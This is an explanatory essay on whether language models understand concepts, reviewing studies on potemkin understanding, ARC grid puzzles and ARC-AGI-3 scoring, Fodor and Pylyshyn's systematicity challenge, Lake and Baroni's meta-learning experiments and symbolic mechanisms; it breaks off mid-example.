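If someone can correctly explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, we normally assume they could recognise or complete one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this holds for language models. In its opening example, GPT-4o explains the scheme clearly, fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then recognises that the word doesn't rhyme.

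The paper defines this kind of failure formally. Let f*(x) be 1 if x is a valid use of a concept and 0 if it isn't, and let f be someone's own interpretation of the concept. An exam can test people with a small set of questions, S, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Any human interpretation that agrees with f* on all of S also agrees with it everywhere else. A model has "potemkin understanding" if:

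f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f(x) ≠ f*(x) for some other x

The term "Potemkin" refers to the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. An exam designed for people is a valid test of a model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

The researchers used definitions as S and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. On the concepts they had defined correctly, they misclassified about 27% of examples, compared with 50% for random guessing. They also failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one.

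These rates don't measure how much worse models are than people, because the study assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it, and students often learn definitions they can't apply. Some tasks also test more than the concept. Recognising a rhyme requires information about how words sound, but models receive words as tokens. Malek and colleagues found that models counted characters much less accurately than words, and they suspect tokenisation is the cause there too.

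A separate test doesn't compare models with people. The researchers had a model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then showed it its own output in a new conversation and asked which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, compared with about 2% for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. But although R1 was consistent on this test, it failed 52% of the editing tasks, more than GPT-4o's 35%. In another test, o3-mini wrote and answered follow-up questions to exam questions it had got right. When it later graded those answers, it was wrong about a third of the time. The newest models in the study are from early 2025, so these figures may not apply to current ones.

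### Habit, ambiguity or a missing concept

People also give familiar answers to altered questions. In 1981, Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", even though they knew the ark was Noah's. The riddle experiment can't show how often people make this kind of mistake, because it excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle. The models, however, had probably seen most of the riddles in training. A fairer comparison would use people who knew the originals as well as the models did.

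Some altered questions also have more than one reasonable answer. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. The answer is that Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, but the horse could still be called Sunday, and Fascendini and colleagues counted that answer as correct. More generally, "How is this possible?" is an odd question to ask about an ordinary event, and suggests there is something to explain. The designers of the rabbit puzzle had the same problem with other items, and added instructions such as "find the simplest valid solution".

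Fascendini and colleagues consider the argument that looking for a trick is rational because questions that look like riddles nearly always have one. They reply that the models still fail to check whether a particular question does. This reply is fair for the black dog question, where "it was daytime" contradicts the text, but less convincing for the cowboy question, where both explanations fit.

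Even when an answer is clearly wrong, the model may have the concept it needs but follow a stronger habit. The three explanations make different predictions about what else should happen when a model fails an altered question:

| Explanation | Same logic in unfamiliar words | Instruction that settles the meaning | People who know the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing concept | Model still fails | Model still fails | Mostly succeed |
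| Strong habit | Model succeeds | Model may still fail | Sometimes make the same error |
| Ambiguous question | Model succeeds if the new words are clearer | Model succeeds | Disagree about the answer |

Habit also predicts that a model will do worse on altered versions of the riddles it has memorised best, as Fascendini's team found. If the models lacked the concepts, memorising the original shouldn't make the altered version harder. Habit more easily explains the improvement on Malek's reworded puzzles and the failures that Qu and Gomes corrected by adjusting attention heads. A missing concept could explain why o1 still failed some of the reworded puzzles.

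The errors in applying defined concepts are harder to attribute to habit, because most of those tasks had no famous answer to mislead the model. Researchers could investigate these errors by teaching a model new concepts in an invented vocabulary, so that it could not have memorised the definitions or the examples.

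## Grid puzzles solved by the wrong rule

Puzzles without words also keep a model from relying on familiar phrasing. The best-known collection is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids of coloured squares. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. An answer counts as correct only if every square is right. Chollet designed the puzzles to need only basic knowledge that people share, such as what an object is and how to count.

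Researchers usually give language models the puzzles as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. Suppose a model receives two examples and a test grid, with 0 for the background:

```
Example 1               Example 2               Test
0 3 0 0     0 0 0 0     2 2 0 0     0 0 0 0     0 7 7 7
0 0 0 0  →  0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0  →  0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0
0 5 5 0     0 5 5 0     4 4 4 0     4 4 4 0     0 1 0 0
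```

Most people would probably say the rule is to remove the upper object. In both examples, the upper object also has fewer squares and a lower digit, so "delete the rarest digit" and "delete the lowest digit above 0" fit equally well. On the test grid, the upper-object rule removes the 7s and leaves the 1, while both shortcuts remove the 1 and leave the 7s. If the test grid had a single 6 above two 8s instead, all three rules would give the same correct answer.

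### Asking for the rule as well as the grid

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues asked models to state the rule along with the answer. They used the puzzles from *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which are easier than Chollet's and cover 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with 30 test grids for each. The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They received the puzzles as digits or as images, and in some runs they could write and execute Python code. The researchers compared the models' answers and rules with those of people who had seen the puzzles as images in the 2023 study.

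The researchers then sorted the rules into three groups by hand. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and each model gave a different kind of answer:

- Intended: Claude removed the topmost and bottommost coloured regions.
- Unintended: Gemini ranked the shapes by size, used their digits to break ties, and removed the first two. This fits the examples but misses the idea.
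- Wrong: o3 removed all the smallest shapes, which doesn't fit the examples.

Gemini's rule gave the wrong grid here, but unintended rules often give the right one. In another puzzle, the solver had to pick out the colour in the middle. Claude listed the rarest digits, chose the second lowest and got the correct answer.

The table shows the results at medium reasoning effort with Python available. The last three columns are shares of the correct grids only.

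| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, digits | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, digits | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, digits | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% |
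| People, images | 73% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

When the grids were presented as digits, o3 produced slightly more correct grids than people did, but 27% of them came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 9% for people. The human figures leave out the 19% of rules that the researchers couldn't classify, often because the participant had written nothing useful. If none of those participants had the intended rule in mind, the share of correct human grids with the intended rule would fall to 74%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the unclassified rules make the size of the difference uncertain. People also never saw the digits, so they couldn't have used them as a shortcut.

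A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how often it finds the intended rule. When incorrect grids are included, o3 and Claude each stated the intended rule for about 57% of the puzzles with digits, although o3's accuracy was 20 points higher. Claude more often stated the right rule but produced a wrong grid, occasionally only because it used the wrong format. More of o3's correct grids came from unintended rules. The researchers also ran 48 of the test grids three times without Python. The three models' accuracy ranged from 61% to 74%, but each stated the intended rule 56% to 60% of the time.

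When the puzzles were shown as images, the models found the intended rule more often than their accuracy suggests. Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% of the puzzles but got only 5.8% of the grids right. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. Access to Python gave none of the models an advantage with digits, but it raised o3's accuracy on images from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because o3 could use image-processing software.

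### Rules about squares that still generalise

Some unintended rules would fail if the puzzle's colours changed. In a puzzle about "above and below", o3's rule was to look upward from the cells with the largest digit, which worked only because of the numbers that happened to represent the colours in the examples. Claude identified the bottom shape in a stack by how densely its colour filled the area around it, which would fail for other shapes.

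Other unintended rules are harder to dismiss. For a puzzle about "inside and outside", Gemini checked whether black squares were connected to the edge of the grid. That is a reasonable definition of being outside a closed shape, and it works for a shape of any size or colour. A person might think of a container and its contents, while the model's rule uses only neighbouring squares. Both could still give the same answer on nearly every puzzle. Beger and colleagues say they regard unintended rules as different from the abstractions people use, not as incorrect. Their figures therefore don't show how many of the models' rules would fail on new puzzles.

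### Testing the rule without asking for it

The rule a model states may not be the one it used, just as a chain of thought may leave out a hint that changed the answer. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule matched the grid the model gave with it. When the grids were written as digits, 92% to 98% of the rules matched, which rules out many careless explanations. But if the intended rule and a shortcut both produce the same grid, the check can't show which one the model used. The stated rules also varied between runs, falling into the same group in all three repeat runs for only about 55% of the test grids.

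Changing the digits avoids this problem. In a preliminary test, the researchers replaced each digit with a symbol such as "?" or "&" and gave the puzzles to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Its accuracy on ARC's original public evaluation set, now called ARC-AGI-1, fell from 77% and 81% in two runs to 63% and 67%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to 17% and 13%. A rule about objects should work equally well in either notation, so the model must have relied partly on the digits. It might have used their numerical order, as in the examples above, or found rows of punctuation harder to read. It still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so it can't have depended entirely on numerical shortcuts.

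Another approach is to test the same rule on more grids, since a shortcut that works on one may fail on another. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids, on the same 16 concepts. The best open model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

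Some of these failures probably come from rules that fit only part of the puzzle, but others may be slips in applying the right rule. A model that always had the right rule but made a mistake on one grid in ten would complete all ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The answer format also matters. Counting was one of the models' best concepts in the earlier study, where o3 scored 80% with digits and people scored 61% with images, but the answers there were often a short row or column. In the new puzzles, the solver has to draw the count as coloured bars on the original grid, and Qwen scored only 33%.

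Mondorf and colleagues also looked for shared concepts in Qwen's internal vectors, which they recorded at the end of the third example. In the layer with the clearest pattern, 73.4% of comparisons showed two puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring something, closer to each other than to a puzzle that required a different one (chance is 50%). For the 16 ConceptARC concepts, the figure was 64.5%. The figure for operations fell only to 71.6% when the researchers compared puzzles that looked alike, so visual similarity doesn't explain most of the effect.

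The model may therefore have an internal state for "move" that is similar across quite different puzzles. That would meet one requirement for a concept, but the researchers did not test whether the answers depend on these states, either by swapping them or in any other way.

### From 3% to 95%

Newer models solve far more of these puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) reported an accuracy of 3.0% for o3 on the harder set. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported 95.0% for its new model. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

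ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the fixed examples with small games. The player receives no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains how the scoring penalises trial and error. The score for completing a level is

(human actions / model actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. If that person needed 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model scores 1%. All the leading models scored below 1% at the launch.

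ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, gives two results for the same model. They differ in the harness, the software that passes text between the game and the model:

| Harness | What the model keeps between actions | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | Its private reasoning, with long conversations condensed | 99.9% |

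### Memory outside the network

The network is the same in both runs, so the 37-point difference comes almost entirely from what it receives back as input. OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could still read its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again after each action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

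Deleting this record is much like deleting steps from a chain of thought, and the large drop shows that the model relies on the record, as expected from a transformer's design. But the model may work out each rule silently and write it down only to remember it. ARC Prize also can't read the reasoning that OpenAI's system preserves, so outsiders don't know how much of it is ordinary language.

The effect may not come mainly from private reasoning, either. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, well above its best score in the standard harness. If that setting turns private reasoning off, there was none to preserve, and the advantage must have come from a better record of the game. In the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with "none" and 17.5% with "low". ARC Prize doesn't explain this result, but the model may put more of its reasoning into its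 notes, which the harness keeps, when it can't reason privately.

Astra often writes its notes in a shorthand it invents for the game. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" lists changes to two parts of a mechanism, which Astra identifies by colour. Other notes record where the player is, which way it faces and whether it is carrying anything. These descriptions seem closer to the object rules that people give than to o3's comparisons of digits, but nobody has graded Astra's rules the way Beger and colleagues graded the earlier models' rules.

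Memory helps a model only if the model can work out what to put in it. In May, a harness with memory and tools for running code scored just 5.2% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on one they didn't, according to The Decoder. Most of the understanding behind the 97.1% score presumably came from the builders.

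### What a near-perfect score settles

Astra's score is better evidence of generalisation than a correct answer to a single grid puzzle. In a game, a mistaken rule soon leads to wrong predictions, and the wasted actions lower the score. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels. It would be very unlikely to do this with rules that worked only by accident. ARC Prize also doesn't publish this set of games, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the score.

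The score can't show whether Astra represents the games as people do. As in Gemini's puzzle, a rule about neighbouring squares could predict every move just as accurately as a rule about containers. The games are also simpler than most real situations because the same action always has the same effect and each game has a fixed goal. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra has reached general human-level intelligence.

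A game can be new to a model and still belong to a familiar type. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, and the model scored 30.2% on the benchmark, nearly four times the previous record. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored lower than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained the model on. One game is little evidence, but it suggests a model can know a set of rules well and still have trouble when they appear in a new combination.

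## An invented language with combinations never shown

Some philosophers think trouble with new combinations is what one should expect from a neural network. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), made the best-known case for this. Their target was connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple connected units, without symbols. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, restate the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

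1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that Ann introduced Bill to Claire can also think that Bill introduced Claire to Ann.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. If thoughts are made of symbols arranged in a structure, the explanation is easy. Whoever has the parts and the structure can rearrange the parts.
4. A network without such symbols might have both thoughts, but it could just as well have had only one. Its systematicity would be an accident.
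5. A network with such symbols would explain systematicity, but only because it implements a symbolic system.
6. So networks either fail to explain thought or merely describe the hardware on which a symbolic mind runs.

In logical notation, the thought that Ann introduced Bill to Claire is I(a, b, c), where I stands for "introduced". The formula contains a, b and c as separate parts, so a system that can build it can also build I(b, c, a), which means that Bill introduced Claire to Ann. The system can also replace a with a variable to conclude that someone introduced Bill to Claire, and the same operation works whoever did the introducing.

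*Systematicity redux* describes steps 4 and 5 as a dilemma for connectionists. Researchers soon built networks meant to escape it, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether any of them did. Others have questioned the first step, arguing that people may be less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed.

### The language of thought

Philosophers call the structure in step 3 a language of thought, or mentalese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* defines the hypothesis as the claim that thinking takes place in a mental language, physically realised in the brain, in which simple representations combine into complex ones. Operations on these representations depend only on their structure. For example, a rule that derives "P" from "P and Q" works whatever P and Q mean.

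A language of thought need not be a language anyone speaks. Rey (1998), in *Language of thought*, points out that people who say they don't think in words could have one, and so could chimpanzees. A model that reasoned entirely in internal vectors could therefore have a language of thought if the vectors had the right structure.

Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, separates several versions of the hypothesis:

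- Representational: some mental states represent things in a language-like way. At a minimum, they have parts that work like subjects and predicates, which form simple sentences, which in turn form complex ones.
- Computational: the system also processes these representations by computation.
- Classical: the representations and computations are digital, as in an ordinary computer. This is Fodor's version.
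- Nonclassical: the computations are not digital, and they depend on many features besides structure.

Versions also differ in how they relate mentalese to natural language. Fodor thought people need mentalese before they can learn a natural language. Another view, which goes back to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, is that people learn a natural language first, then internalise it and think in it.

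Piccinini argues that evidence about neurons rules out the Classical version and supports a Nonclassical one for some human thought. His argument concerns brains, so it can't settle what happens in a transformer. But it shows that one can reject Fodor's digital symbols and still believe in structured thoughts.

### Colours for dax, wif and lug

Researchers can at least test whether a network behaves systematically. In SCAN, a test that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018, a network translates instructions into actions, such as "walk twice" into WALK WALK. In one version, the training data contains "jump" only on its own, and the network must then carry out instructions like "jump around right twice and walk thrice". The 2018 paper, *Generalization without Systematicity*, found that recurrent networks, an older design, generalized but not systematically. A transformer with ordinary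 training did no better in Lake and Baroni's 2023 paper, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, where it got 99.3% of the new instructions in this test wrong.

Their 2023 paper reports a way of training a transformer that reduced this error to 0.2%. Its main experiment uses an invented language whose sentences describe rows of coloured circles. Four words name colours. Suppose that "dax" is red, "wif" is green, "lug" is blue and "zup" is yellow. Three other words do something to the colours around them:

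| Word | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| fep | Repeats the colour before it three times | dax fep → red red red |
| blicket | Puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it | wif blicket dax → green red green |
| kiki | Swaps what comes before it with what comes after it | dax kiki lug → blue red |

Consider the instruction "wif blicket dax kiki lug". The examples show that "kiki" applies last, so it divides the instruction into two parts:

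wif blicket dax → green red green  
lug → blue  
swap the two parts → blue green red green

The learner gets 14 examples and then 10 new instructions. One colour word, "zup", has the same role as "jump". It appears in the examples only by itself, never with "fep", "blicket" or "kiki". A learner who understands the words as separate parts should still know that "zup fep" means yellow yellow yellow.

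Lake and Baroni gave this task to 25 people, with different words and colours for each person. The participants gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time. Guessing would get a two-circle answer right only 2.8% of the time, and longer answers even less often. In about a quarter of their errors, participants translated each word into a single circle, as if "fep" were also a colour.

### Practice on 100,000 grammars

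The network was a standard transformer with only 1.4 million parameters. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 small, randomly generated grammars, each with four colour words and three function words. "Dax" might mean red in one grammar and reverse the order of two colours in the next, so memorising a word's meaning did not help. Each input contained a set of examples and a new instruction from the same grammar, and the network had to work out the meanings from the examples. Training a network to learn from examples in this way is called meta-learning.

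For the test, Lake and Baroni froze the network's parameters and gave it a grammar that had not occurred in training.

| | Correct answers | Correct when the answer was longer than any in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.7% | 72.5% |
| Network, answers sampled at random from its probabilities | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| Network, most probable answers, best training run | 100% | 100% |
| Same design, trained only on the 14 examples | 0% | 0% |

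The close match between people and the sampled answers is less impressive because the researchers replaced the right answer in 20% of the training questions with one that imitated typical human mistakes, and they chose this share to match human accuracy. The two networks' scores of 100% and 0% are more informative. The networks have the same design, so the difference comes from practice at working out new words from examples. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar effect in another network, which could handle new pairings of colours and animals after meta-learning on many tasks.

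Lake and Baroni concluded that they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but they also described limits. On SCAN, their method solved three tests with new combinations of words but failed every item in a test that required longer sequences of actions. It also failed on sentences with new structures in another benchmark. They concluded that the method handles new instructions in a new grammar that resembles the training grammars, but doesn't by itself extend to other kinds of grammar.

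### Repeating nine times instead of three

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the limits of the network's ability. They used a version trained only on correct answers because it was the most accurate. They report that the other versions have the same problems.

They began by keeping the grammar and the examples the same and changing only the instruction. Of 100 randomly generated instructions, the network got 51 right under every assignment of words to colours and 25 wrong under every assignment. The rest depended on the assignment. One of the instructions it had trouble with was "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep", which means:

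dax blicket zup → red yellow red  
zup fep → yellow yellow yellow  
swap the two parts → yellow yellow yellow red yellow red

The network was right under 46% of the assignments, or 64% when the examples came in random order, as Lake had suggested. Yet it had solved "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep" in the original test. Goodale and Mascarenhas compare this to a person who understands one sentence about Ann introducing Bill but not another with the names changed. The original test was easier than it looked, so the comparison is not quite fair. The answer to the original instruction is six yellow circles, so the network could have put the parts in the wrong order and still been right.

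The colour assigned to the held-out word also affected accuracy, although it has nothing to do with the rules. With the examples in a fixed order, accuracy on the harder instruction was 62% when the held-out word meant green and 16% when it meant yellow.

Goodale and Mascarenhas then altered the grammar by changing how many times "fep" repeats a colour. During training, every function word had produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn to repeat a colour two to eight times, though less accurately as the number grew. It could not learn to repeat a colour once or nine times. It failed even when the examples included the same instruction with its answer, so that it only had to copy the answer.

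Finally, they retrained the network with different mixtures of rules. The original training data contained more short rules than long ones. When they made every length from two to eight equally common, the network had trouble generalising at all. When they left out rules that produced four circles, it could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, even though its training data included rules that produced three and five.

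The network seems to have learned something closer to a set of separate rules for particular numbers than the general idea of repeating a colour *n* times. The length of the answer could explain the failure at nine, since the network had never had to write more than eight circles. But length can't explain the failure at four, because answers with four circles would still have occurred in training, for instance when an instruction listed four colours.

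### How much of the claim survives

The failures with altered rules narrow Lake and Baroni's claim more than they refute it. Lake and Baroni had already said that their method doesn't handle forms of generalisation it hasn't practised, although a reader might not have expected this to include going from eight repetitions to nine. The network still learned thousands of combinations it had never been shown, while a transformer with ordinary training learned none.

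The failures within the original grammar are more damaging. The network scored 100% on ten instructions, which suggested that it had mastered the grammar, but its failures on other instructions show that it had not. Lake and Baroni could reply that they claimed only human-like systematicity, and people made mistakes on about a fifth of the original questions. Nobody has given the new instructions to people. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, and it is hard to imagine someone who can repeat a colour three times or five times but not four. But some of the 100 random instructions may confuse people too.

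The results suggest that meta-learning makes a small transformer much more systematic within a narrow family of problems, though even there it is not always systematic.

### Behaving systematically and having to

Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that no score, however high, could meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, which was to explain why minds that can think one combination can always think the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could behave systematically.

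A language might have only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A system could store them as a list of four unrelated items and use them all perfectly. Its behaviour would be systematic, but the list could just as easily have left out bRa. A system that instead builds sentences by putting the name a or b on each side of R can produce all four once it has those parts.

One demand is that a system handle every recombination of what it knows, which experiments can test directly. The other is that its structure guarantee this ability. Lake and Baroni's transformer partly meets the first demand but not the second, since the same design scored 0% with different training. Lake and Baroni say its systematicity comes from the data and is not inherent in the architecture.

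A theory of the mind may not have to guarantee systematicity. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that one could design a symbolic system with gaps, for example by adding a rule that only *a* may come first, but they point out that a system without gaps doesn't need the extra rule. Symbols therefore make systematicity the default without making it inevitable. Human systematicity may also depend on practice. Lake and Baroni note that young children combine words less well than adults do, and that people need years of schooling to master mathematics and logic. If practice does matter, a reliable kind of training could be part of the explanation. Lake and Baroni's own procedure can't be that training, because no child practises on 100,000 artificial grammars, and they accept that it is not a realistic model of development.

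The requirement that a concept combine with new partners concerns how a network behaves. A state for "China" meets it by working in questions about capitals, languages and continents, even if the network's design didn't ensure that it would. To find out whether something in a trained network ensures this, researchers have to look inside for circuits that implement abstract rules.

### What makes an object "wudsy"

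A large language model's training is far more varied than that of Lake and Baroni's network, but it includes no special training on invented grammars. GPT-4 scored only 58% on their task, according to results that Goodale and Mascarenhas cite from the 2023 paper's supplement.

Language models did better in an experiment with logical rules. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, used a task in which people had to learn what makes an object "wudsy". The learner sees a few objects, such as a medium blue rectangle, decides which of them are wudsy, gets the correct answers and moves on to the next set. Of the 112 rules, 34 depend only on an object's own features, as in "blue or small". The others depend on the rest of the set, as in "same shape as a yellow object". These are the accuracies on the last quarter of the objects, when learners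 had the most evidence:

| | Own features | Other objects in the set |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |

But the models may not have found the same rules as people did. Loo and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to state its rule. On the simpler rules, it classified 96.3% of objects consistently with the rule it stated. However, its final stated rule was equivalent to the correct one for only 44.1% of the simpler rules, and for none of the rules that referred to other objects. It tended to string together descriptions of objects it had seen. When the rule was "one of the smallest", it answered with a list that included large objects, medium triangles and small rectangles, which fitted only 35% of the evidence. People might build similar lists, but when the researchers who first ran the task asked participants for their rules, the answers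 were too vague to compare.

Loo and colleagues then trained Gemma further on people's answers, including their mistakes. On new sets of objects, the model's probabilities accounted for 84.8% of the variation in human answers, more than the best symbolic model did, which searches for rules built from logical operators such as "and", "or" and "not". Gemma matched human answers just as well on 20 rules left out of the training, such as new arrangements of familiar operators. But the training made almost no difference on two rules about whether an object had the majority or minority colour in its set, an idea absent from the training rules. Training on the invented grammars also helped with new combinations of familiar parts but not with a new part.

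These results bear on step 5 of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. Loo and colleagues think Gemma is unlikely to be merely implementing the symbolic model, because Gemma fits people's answers better than that model does, and GPT-4 states different rules from it. They say they can't tell whether the difference comes from the logical concepts or from how the models search for a rule. A network could also implement some other symbolic system that nobody has compared it with. Both language models are old, so their scores don't show how well current ones would do.

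### Instructions that give away the solution

Two papers from 2026 question whether tests like SCAN measure the right thing. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, point out that an instruction such as "jump twice" already specifies the actions and their order, so the network has to interpret a combination but not find one. In their own task, a network is given two 6 × 6 boards of digits and must find a series of moves that turns one into the other. The moves shift or swap rows and columns or rotate small blocks, so one move can partly undo another.

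Qi and colleagues trained small transformers on 30 million such problems. The largest model solved 79.6% of ordinary new problems, but only 55.3% of a set with more combinations of moves whose effects cancel out, and 15.8% of the hardest third of that set. The gap remained when no solution was longer than those in training. When they gave the model every move except the last, or limited how much the moves interfered with one another, its success rate rose to about what it was on ordinary problems.

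Finding a solution is harder than following instructions, but it may be a different ability from the one Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. Someone can understand every turn of a Rubik's cube and still be unable to solve it. The low scores are therefore better evidence about planning than about whether the network can interpret new combinations.

Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, raise a problem specific to large language models. A test of new combinations requires that the model has never seen them, and nobody can be sure of this when the model was trained on much of the internet. They also object that a right answer doesn't show whether the model understood how the parts combine.

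They therefore showed models every combination and asked for a program that reproduces them. In their task, a string of four letters determines a 4 × 4 grid of dots and stars. Each position in the string has two possible letters, which makes 16 strings, and each letter fixes four squares of the grid. A program can exploit this structure or simply list all 16 grids. Xu and colleagues measure its size by counting the letters and squares in its rules:

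one rule per letter: 8 × (1 letter + 4 squares) = 40  
one entry per string: 16 × (4 letters + 16 squares) = 320

When each letter controlled one row of the grid, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote programs with an average size of 47, so it had found nearly all of the structure. When each letter controlled four squares scattered at random, the average size was 318. These programs still reproduced almost every grid, but they were essentially lists, like the stored conversations in Block's machine. Gemini 2.5 Pro did somewhat better on the scattered squares, with an average of 292. GPT-4o's programs got nearly every grid wrong in every arrangement.

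A score based on correct grids would have rated o3-mini's rules and lists about equally. With only 16 strings to cover, a list is a reasonable program, so writing one doesn't prove that the model couldn't have found the rule. But the programs show that the model can write a rule for how parts combine when the pattern is familiar, such as rows, and use a list when it isn't.

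## Rules that apply to any token: symbols inside the network

A program that a model writes can contain a general rule even if the network itself works in some other way. One such rule, x + x = 2x, holds whether x is 3 or 86, because nothing in it depends on the number. A state inside a network works like this x, and counts here as a symbol, if it meets three conditions:

- It stands for a role, such as "whatever came first", and not just for one particular item.
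- Any item can fill the role, including one the network has never met there.
- Later steps treat the state in the same way whatever fills the role.

Swapping "spider" for "ant" doesn't test whether a model has a rule that applies to any token, because the model could have a state for each animal and still have learned separately what follows from each. Many cognitive scientists have thought this difference crucial. As Keller and Eisenmann recount, Newell and Simon claimed in 1976 that manipulating symbols is both necessary and sufficient for a physical system to have general intelligence.

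### Binding words to roles

Vectors seem poorly suited to this job. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) use the sentence "cats chase dogs" to explain the difficulty. If a network just adds the vectors for the three words, "dogs chase cats" gives the same total. The network also has to record which word is the subject. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

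Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, proposed a solution in 1990. Each filler (here, a word) and each role has a vector. The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a grid. The method then adds the grids for all the filler-role pairs.

Suppose that "cats" is (2, 1), "dogs" is (1, 3), the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes:

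```
cats ⊗ subject     dogs ⊗ object     total
    2   2              1  -1          3   1
    1   1       +      3  -3     =    4  -2
```

For "dogs chase cats", the total has the rows (3, −1) and (4, 2). The left column is the same in both totals because it is the sum of the two words. The right column depends on who chases whom.

To find the subject, one multiplies each row of the total by the subject vector, adds the results and divides by 2:

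(3 × 1 + 1 × 1) / 2 = 2  
(4 × 1 − 2 × 1) / 2 = 1

This gives (2, 1), or "cats", and the object vector gives (1, 3), or "dogs". The same procedure would recover any other pair of words, so it meets the last two conditions for a symbol. It is exact as long as no role's vector is a mixture of the others. Vectors can therefore do what symbols do, but this doesn't show whether training leads a network to use them this way.

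### Completing a pattern of arbitrary tokens

The best-known evidence that it can comes from Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave models prompts like this one:

```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

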